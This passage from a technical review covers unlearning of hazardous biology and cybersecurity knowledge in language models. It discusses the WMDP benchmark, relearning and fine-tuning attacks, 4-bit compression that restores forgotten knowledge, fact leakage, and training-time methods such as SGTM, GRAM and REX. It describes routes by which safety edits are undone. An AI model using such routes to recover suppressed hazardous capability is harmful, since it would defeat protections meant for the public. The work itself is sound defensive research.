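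To find out why, the researchers checked whether the forget documents cover the material in the questions. They searched the documents for the longer words in each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read the first five cybersecurity matches. Four were coincidences. For example, an answer about special characters in Windows passwords matched the word "specially" in a document about graphics memory on Android phones. Another question asked for the output of a short C program, which a model has to work out rather than recall. Only one of the five documents contained information that would help answer the question.

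From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget documents teach the answers to roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is very rough, because one match in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, so the share of questions could be anywhere from almost none to a third. The word search also misses answers made up of short words or abbreviations. The researchers had a reason to look for this explanation, since it accounts for their method's weak result. They inspected none of the biology matches, so the argument doesn't extend to biology.

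Even so, the examples show that an edit can lower the cybersecurity score without erasing any of the knowledge in the forget set. RMU brings the score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must also be failing many questions that the forget documents never covered. Hu and colleagues suggest that RMU disrupts reasoning across the whole domain. A biosecurity or cybersecurity team may want that, and Hu and colleagues agree that WMDP remains useful for measuring whether a model still has hazardous abilities. But network defenders also need to trace what a program does, so a score near 25% may indicate collateral damage as well as success.

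This also affects how to interpret the comparison with the curvature edit of Merullo and colleagues, which targets stored items. If WMDP largely measures ability in a domain, such an edit could delete many memorized facts but barely change the score.

### Recovery after further training

Sondej and Yang report that their method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's WMDP accuracy, measured after a fine-tuning attack, while doing very little general damage. SIFT and Spectral Unlearning don't appear to have a published relearning test on WMDP. The relearning test for orthogonal boundary unlearning used Qwen, which had almost nothing to recover, and not Granite, which had lost far more. After unlearning with K-FADE, the curvature-based method, further training restored nearly all of the lost biology accuracy.

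Choi and colleagues ran a relearning test on TOFU. They made models forget a tenth of the data, retrained them on a random tenth of the forgotten data, and measured how much of an answer a model had to be given before it could complete the rest. For all three unlearning objectives, models edited with spectral updates recovered less than those edited with ordinary updates. With NPO and spectral updates, recovery stayed close to that of a model that had never learned the forgotten data.

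Their explanation is that spectral updates move the activations for forgotten text further from their original position, so bringing them back takes more training. If that is right, the edit has made the knowledge harder to recover but has not removed it, and a longer attack might still succeed. TOFU is also an easier case than WMDP because the model learned the TOFU facts through recent fine-tuning.

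Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on the same benchmark, using 40 forgotten examples and 200 training steps. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers. This rose by 0.05 in a model that had never seen the forgotten data, which shows how much a model could learn from the 40 examples alone. The rise was 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU, although NPO and RMU had started near zero. NPO therefore looks fragile in this study, though it looked durable in the previous one. The two studies used different measures and trained their models differently, so a ranking of methods by durability may not hold outside the test that produced it.

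Edited models might also recover knowledge when nobody is trying to restore it. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, studies why ordinary training so easily reverses fine-tuning on narrow data. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then trained it on pretraining text again. At each step, they split the change in loss on the fine-tuning data into two parts,

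ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the weights, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its curvature. The first part is harmful when the two kinds of training pull in opposite directions. The second can do harm even when they don't.

Suppose fine-tuning has reached a minimum, so g is zero. If later training moves the weights by 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 4, the fine-tuning loss rises by 0.02. If the curvature is 400, it rises by 2. In the experiment, as the share of narrow data in the fine-tuning mix increased, the curvature along the path back grew and ordinary training undid the result more easily.

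Unlearning is also fine-tuning on narrow data, so the same thing may happen to it. That would help explain why, in Doshi and Stickland's tests, training on unrelated text restored most of what two unlearning methods had suppressed. It would also mean a company could bring back hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning an edited model for customer service. But the experiment did not involve unlearning, and Pythia-70M is about a hundred times smaller than Zephyr-7B. Measuring the curvature of the forget loss in models edited with ordinary and spectral updates would show whether spectral updates reach more stable solutions.

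### Compression to four bits

Developers and users often compress a finished model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which takes four bits to store. If an edit changed a weight by much less than the gap between levels, the edited weight will usually round to the same level as the original. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 4-bit compression restored up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. It estimates that an edit spread over all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B can change each one by at most about 0.000002 without harming retained knowledge, while the smallest gap between levels is about 0.0008.

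Rounding does not entirely erase such edits, though they conclude that it does. If weights are spread evenly between levels, the edit will push about one in 380 over a boundary, and each of those weights then moves by a whole gap. The average change across many weights stays about the same, but with a lot of added noise. This may be why the recovery they measured was fairly modest.

The table shows some of their results on WMDP's biology questions with Llama 3.1 8B. MANSU is their own method.

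| Method | Before compression | After compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.3% | not reported | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, all layers | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

The model unlearned with gradient ascent on all layers regained 5 of the 50 points it had lost. The largest rebound in the WMDP tests was 13.3 points, for SimNPO on the cybersecurity questions with Qwen3 8B. In many other cases the score barely changed. Methods that pushed the score close to random guessing on this model also ruined its general ability.

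MANSU selects the ten MLP layers that seem most involved in answering the hazardous questions. It changes only weights with low Fisher information on the retain set and, after training, enlarges any change smaller than the gap between rounding levels. Its score fell another four points after compression, which Sadhu and colleagues attribute to rounding that amplifies the edit. But they did not compress the unedited model, and compression can slightly lower any model's accuracy, so some of that drop may be unrelated to unlearning. MANSU also left a good deal of knowledge in place, particularly in Qwen3 8B, which still answered 61.7% of the biology questions correctly, down from 80.3% before the edit.

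The choice of layers did matter. When MANSU edited the same number of randomly chosen layers in Llama, biology accuracy fell only to 50.0%, and MMLU dropped to 47.0%. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that it can matter which stage of processing an edit changes, although the comparison used only one random set of layers.

They did not test RMU, which they describe as leaving the weights unedited, although it changes the weights of three layers. RMU's changes might survive compression better than edits spread over the whole model because they are concentrated in so few layers. SIFT and Spectral Unlearning don't seem to have been tested this way either.

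### Which facts leak

Some facts may survive an edit more often than others, even when the edit holds up on average. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2026) examines whether these are the facts most closely connected to other knowledge. The study used two subjects, the *Harry Potter* books and US senators from 2000 to 2010, and four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

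To measure entanglement, they built a network of people, places and events that appear together in the source texts. Each question's score is the sum of the contributions from the names it mentions. A central figure contributes 1, and any other name's contribution is multiplied by 0.85 for each step between it and the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry Potter and a minor character two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

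Before unlearning, the models answered highly entangled questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Retraining the models to continue the text to be forgotten in generic ways weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so entangled facts were still the most likely to leak. A second method raises the loss on the forget set and penalizes changes in the model's output on the retain set. After this method, the correlation was between −0.14 and −0.25, meaning the models answered highly entangled questions correctly less often than other questions.

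Shah and colleagues suggest that the first method hides the answer but leaves the routes to it intact. The second repeatedly changes weights that many of the forgotten facts share, which damages the most connected facts most. They also rewrote questions to include more names without changing the information sought. This raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% after the first method but lowered it from 13% to 4% after the second.

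They treat this as evidence that entanglement causes the difference. But the rewriting changed only the question and left the way the model stores the fact unchanged. Replacing "he" with a character's name also gives the model a better hint, which could explain the first result, though not the second. Their measure also differs from that of Wybitul and colleagues, who compared the models' internal representations of different subjects.

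Hazardous biology has many connections to textbook science, so if these results carry over, a method that only hides answers would leave some of the most connected facts recoverable. Shah and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, before any unlearning, which questions would still get a factual answer afterwards. At its best, it ranked a question that leaked above one that didn't 83% of the time. A biosecurity team could use a similar classifier to decide which questions to test most thoroughly, but would have to fit it separately for each unlearning method, because the same connections that predict a leak after one method can predict forgetting after another.

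## Experiments that build the separation in during training

The edits described so far start from models trained in the ordinary way, which does nothing to keep different bodies of knowledge apart. Some researchers instead change the training so that chosen knowledge collects in a part of the network that they can delete. Their experiments show what separable knowledge looks like in the weights. If deletion works well in these models and poorly in ordinary ones, ordinary training probably doesn't produce the separation that a spectral cut would need.

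### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering, which removes text on the hazardous subject before training starts, is the standard of comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. They had a language model extract key terms from papers on hazardous biology, then flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. A weaker filter used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. The classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

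Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores on hazardous biology.

Before any attack, though, circuit breaking gave lower scores than filtering on multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking pushes a finished model's activations on hazardous text away from their usual directions, and fine-tuning quickly undid it. A model trained on almost no text about a subject can therefore outscore one that still holds the knowledge in its weights. This may be partly because multiple-choice questions contain clues to their answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they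 built stricter versions of the test. An unlearned model that scores 25% may be doing worse than a model without the knowledge would.

Filtering also has gaps. Like the curvature-edited model, the filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering out whole fields of science gives lasting protection, but filtering out niche topics doesn't. This is probably because a model can quickly learn a niche topic if it already knows the field around it. The curvature edit, by contrast, is biased toward removing isolated items.

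Some newer methods improve on filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens gives a better balance between removal and retention. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter out medical text and also train the model at intervals during pretraining to predict such text badly. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. Training can therefore make removal more durable than filtering alone does, by making the subject harder to learn.

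### Confining biology to part of the network

Filtering produces one model per training run, and the model still learns from any hazardous text the filter misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on all the text but controls which weights each kind of text can change. (*LACUNA* used the same idea to plant personal data in known weights.) *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

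In each of the model's 16 blocks, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP hidden units for biology. This is about 2% of a block's weights. Training then depended on the label of each article:

- On biology articles, the whole model runs, but only the reserved weights change.
- On a random 10% of other articles, training switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
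- On the remaining articles, every weight is active and every weight can change.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The original form of gradient routing interfered with learning more than SGTM does. It stopped the gradient at the activation of each protected hidden unit, which also kept the gradient from passing through the unit to earlier layers. The unit's output weights could still change, because their gradient is the unit's activation times the gradient at the output. SGTM computes every gradient normally and then discards those for the protected weights.

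Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak one removed articles labeled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on each group of subjects. A negative number means the model did better than the ordinary one, because its training covered fewer subjects.

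| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and harmed neighboring subjects less than the strict filter did. However, it removed only slightly more biology than the weak filter and harmed medicine and chemistry much more. The paper argues that SGTM offers the better balance because it forgets more biology at any level of other knowledge, but this comparison is between a finished SGTM model and filtered models partway through their training.

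The clearest advantage over filtering comes when some labels are missing. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The final model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that missed the same stories would have left all of them in the training data. Once labeled text has made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabeled Spanish mostly changes those weights too, an effect researchers call absorption.

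To test durability, they fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until each matched the ordinary model on biology. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or SGTM. SGTM's removal was therefore about as durable as training on little biology in the first place. When the models started with equal general knowledge, however, the SGTM model at first recovered faster than the weakly filtered one, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially.

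### What a removable region costs

Before deletion, the SGTM model was already so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. The reserved weights had to learn the subject with almost no adaptation from the rest of the network. A looser version reserved more units and also let training on biology change the word embeddings and the MLP output matrices. This cut the compute penalty before deletion to 30%, but left somewhat more biology knowledge afterwards. Learning a subject well seems to involve changing weights that other subjects use, and each such change makes the subject harder to remove.

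When SGTM deletes 64 hidden units to remove knowledge, it subtracts a matrix of rank at most 64 from an MLP matrix whose full rank is 1,024. The knowledge therefore occupies relatively few directions, but these need not be at either end of the singular-value ordering. Suppose three hidden units have perpendicular weight vectors of lengths 10, 5 and 1, and training has put biology in the second. The singular values are then 10, 5 and 1, and biology has the middle one, so truncating from either end would remove something else first.

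Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, reduce the cost by adding weights instead of reserving existing ones. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP for every restricted subject:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

Here h is the incoming activation, E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on, and each mᵢ is 1 if the user may access that module's subject and 0 if not. Text on virology always trains the virology module but trains the shared weights only some of the time (half, in the main experiment). The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

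One GRAM model nearly matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the training compute. When the researchers labeled only half of the training text, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering did. They estimated that an ordinary model would reach GRAM's remaining knowledge of the removed subjects after 60% of its training, and that of the filtered models after 85%.

The 60% figure can make the removal look less successful than it was, because it is based on loss on virology text, and much of that loss falls as a model learns English and general science. Roland and colleagues suspect that this is why removal looked stronger as they scaled their models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, since a larger share of a bigger model's improvement on virology text comes from learning virology itself. They tested recovery with only about half a million tokens per subject, far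 fewer than in the SGTM test. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since reported using gradient routing to fine-tune models with 32 billion parameters, but there is no published pretraining run at that size.

### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Researchers can also use SGTM to test whether entanglement makes unlearning damaging. Earlier studies compared different data or different unlearning methods on one model, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the model's own structure. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six copies of the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps and ordinary training before that. They did not delete the reserved weights, because they were using SGTM only to change how the model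 represents biology.

To measure that effect, they ran 1,024 passages from each pair of subject groups through each model and averaged each passage's final-layer activations into a single point. They then used three measures of the distance between the biology points and the other points. The first compares the spread within each group with the distance between groups. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the groups' averages after a nonlinear transformation. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects the points onto many random lines and measures how far one group would have to move along each line to match the other.

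Biology moved away from other subjects on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, the researchers measured the distance between subjects close to biology, such as medicine, and everything else, two groups that SGTM was not used to separate. These also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to every model, with five random seeds for each setting. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on words the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on text whose knowledge should be kept while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The table compares the damage to other subjects once each method had raised the biology loss by 0.4.

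| Method | Damage in the ordinary model, relative to the most disentangled ones |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times |
| RMU | about 4 times |

The result for gradient ascent is the most convincing, because the models fell into the same two clusters as in the entanglement measurements. For weight divergence, the differences were within the margin of error. RMU did very little damage to any model, and the model with 20% SGTM did as well as the most disentangled ones, which the entanglement scores don't explain. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the ordinary model, while the models showed no clear order under RMU.

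Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge a remaining confound, which is that SGTM changes the training procedure and so may change other properties of the model along with entanglement. It puts biology knowledge in a small set of weights, so it also changes where that knowledge is stored. It also makes the model worse at biology, judging by the 85% penalty that Shilov and colleagues measured before deletion. The researchers measured each model's rise in loss from its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may represent a different amount of lost knowledge in a model that knew less to begin with. Stopping the ordinary model's training early, when its biology loss matched an SGTM model's, would help to rule this out.

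The experiment still gives direct evidence about ordinary training. Gradient ascent did the most damage to the model trained that way. None of the three methods uses a spectrum, so it remains open whether a spectral edit would do similar damage.

### Verbatim text

Repeated passages need a different design because a developer may want the model to learn from them without being able to recite them. Ghosal and colleagues first tried simple gradient masking, in which repeated stories changed only the memorization neurons and other stories changed only the general neurons. The general neurons learned less because they never trained on the repeated stories. They also learned to rely on the memorization neurons, so deleting those neurons damaged general performance, and the damage grew as training went on. SGTM addresses this dependence by switching off its reserved weights for some of the text.

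The Memorization Sinks method trains the general neurons on every passage. It also gives each passage an ID that selects a subset of "sink" neurons from a shared pool. The same subset is active each time that passage appears, and different passages use different subsets that partly overlap. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool. In the small-scale experiments, the pool held 30% of each MLP's neurons.

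The method relies on general patterns recurring in many passages, which keep strengthening them. Every other passage disturbs what the general neurons learn about one passage's exact wording, so in ordinary training the model forgets the wording and relearns it each time the passage returns. Sink neurons are active less often, so they keep the wording, which weakens the training signal for the general neurons to relearn it. The averaging argument for curvature uses the same contrast between patterns shared by many examples and details specific to one.

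Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Memorization had made the loss on repeated stories lower than the loss on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did. Deletion didn't remove all of the memorization. In a smaller experiment, it raised the loss on repeated stories to only about two thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorized them. The researchers left tests of resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

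This result is mixed for a curvature edit. It supports the idea that general and rote learning behave differently during training, but both methods that Ghosal and colleagues used to remove natural stories from ordinary models did worse than deleting the sinks. A fair comparison would apply the curvature edit to the same ordinary models and measure the same two losses.

### REX: moving knowledge after training

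The methods above require a new pretraining run. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to create a removable region in a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Their method, REX, described in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of their three models, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

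REX has five steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, and add a copy of each. Weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router, and ordinary text can't use the new experts at all. Extra penalties steer hazardous text toward the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
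4. Apply a light round of RMU to the experts that remain.
5. For later fine-tuning, put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model, and delete them again before release.

In Qwen, deleting the new experts lowers accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changes MMLU accuracy by less than three points. This main result compares only two versions of the model, both of which have been through RMU, and leaves out the other versions.

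| Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

After deletion alone, the model still scored 62.9%, far above chance. Most of what it needed to answer the questions was therefore still in the original experts, the attention layers and other shared weights. The cleanup lowered the score more than deletion did.

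Jin and colleagues interpret the return to 80.8% as evidence that the new experts store the knowledge. But the new experts may also let hazardous text bypass the layers that RMU scrambled, so that later layers can use knowledge they had kept. The training settings make this more plausible. In the Qwen biology run, the new experts stayed fixed after copying, while this stage changed the original experts and trained the router to direct the text.

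The effect of deletion depended on which experts were removed. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the biology score to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. But the removal was less selective than the MMLU average suggests. After deletion and RMU, Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, and from 81.7% to 79.0% on all other subjects.

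The durability test used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with life-science material left out.

| Qwen3.5, WMDP biology | Before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU baseline | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts in place | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deletion | 32.4% | 63.0% |

The rise to only 42.8% is much better than RMU's return to 78.3%, but it depends on the developer fine-tuning with the new experts attached, and someone who downloads the released model doesn't have them. The 63.0% in the last row is closer to that user's situation, and it nearly matches the score from deletion without RMU. Intern-S2 shows the same match (64.6% and 64.3%), though the third model, Gemma 4, recovered less. In the first two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU cleanup but not the effect of deletion.

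This suggests another reason for the 42.8%. While the new experts are attached, hazardous text has a working route through the network, so fine-tuning may do little to repair the scrambled one. Fine-tuning the delivered model again might repair it. Jin and colleagues don't report a second round of fine-tuning or any attack that trains on hazardous biology.

Before the second step, the copied experts received 17% to 27% of the router's weight on hazardous biology text, depending on the model, and afterwards they received 65% to 76%. Ordinary training had made the router favor some experts for this subject, but most of the weight still went to others. This is a problem for any edit that relies on hazardous knowledge already being concentrated in one place, whether the edit targets experts or singular directions.

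### Labels and costs

A spectral edit has one practical advantage over all of these methods, which is that it asks for little labeling and almost no training.

| Method | What the developer has to label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Text to leave out | A training run for each version of the model |
| SGTM | Part of the text to forget, and some safe text | About 5% of training compute on general subjects |
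| GRAM | Text on each restricted subject | Extra modules in every layer |
| Memorization Sinks | Which passages are copies of each other | Neurons that the final model can't use |
| REX | Hazardous text and ordinary text | 273 million tokens of training for Qwen biology, plus RMU |
| Curvature edit | Some memorized passages, to choose settings | 20% higher perplexity in OLMo-2 7B |

Good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Memorization Sinks tolerated errors in 10% of its identification numbers but worked much worse with errors in half of them. SGTM and GRAM need fewer labels because of absorption. A curvature edit can't exploit absorption because it begins after training has determined where the model stores everything.

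The labels also identify virology as the subject to isolate, whereas a curvature ordering depends on how widely the model uses each direction. The six models of Wybitul and colleagues could be used to test whether the two approaches can be combined, since all six were trained on the same articles and differ only in their training procedure. Researchers could estimate each model's curvature on text without biology, remove the flattest directions, and compare the damage to biology with the damage to medicine. If the removal became more selective as the share of SGTM steps rose, the main obstacle to spectral removal would be the way models ordinarily learn. If it was no more selective even in the fully masked model, the problem would be using curvature to choose which directions to remove.
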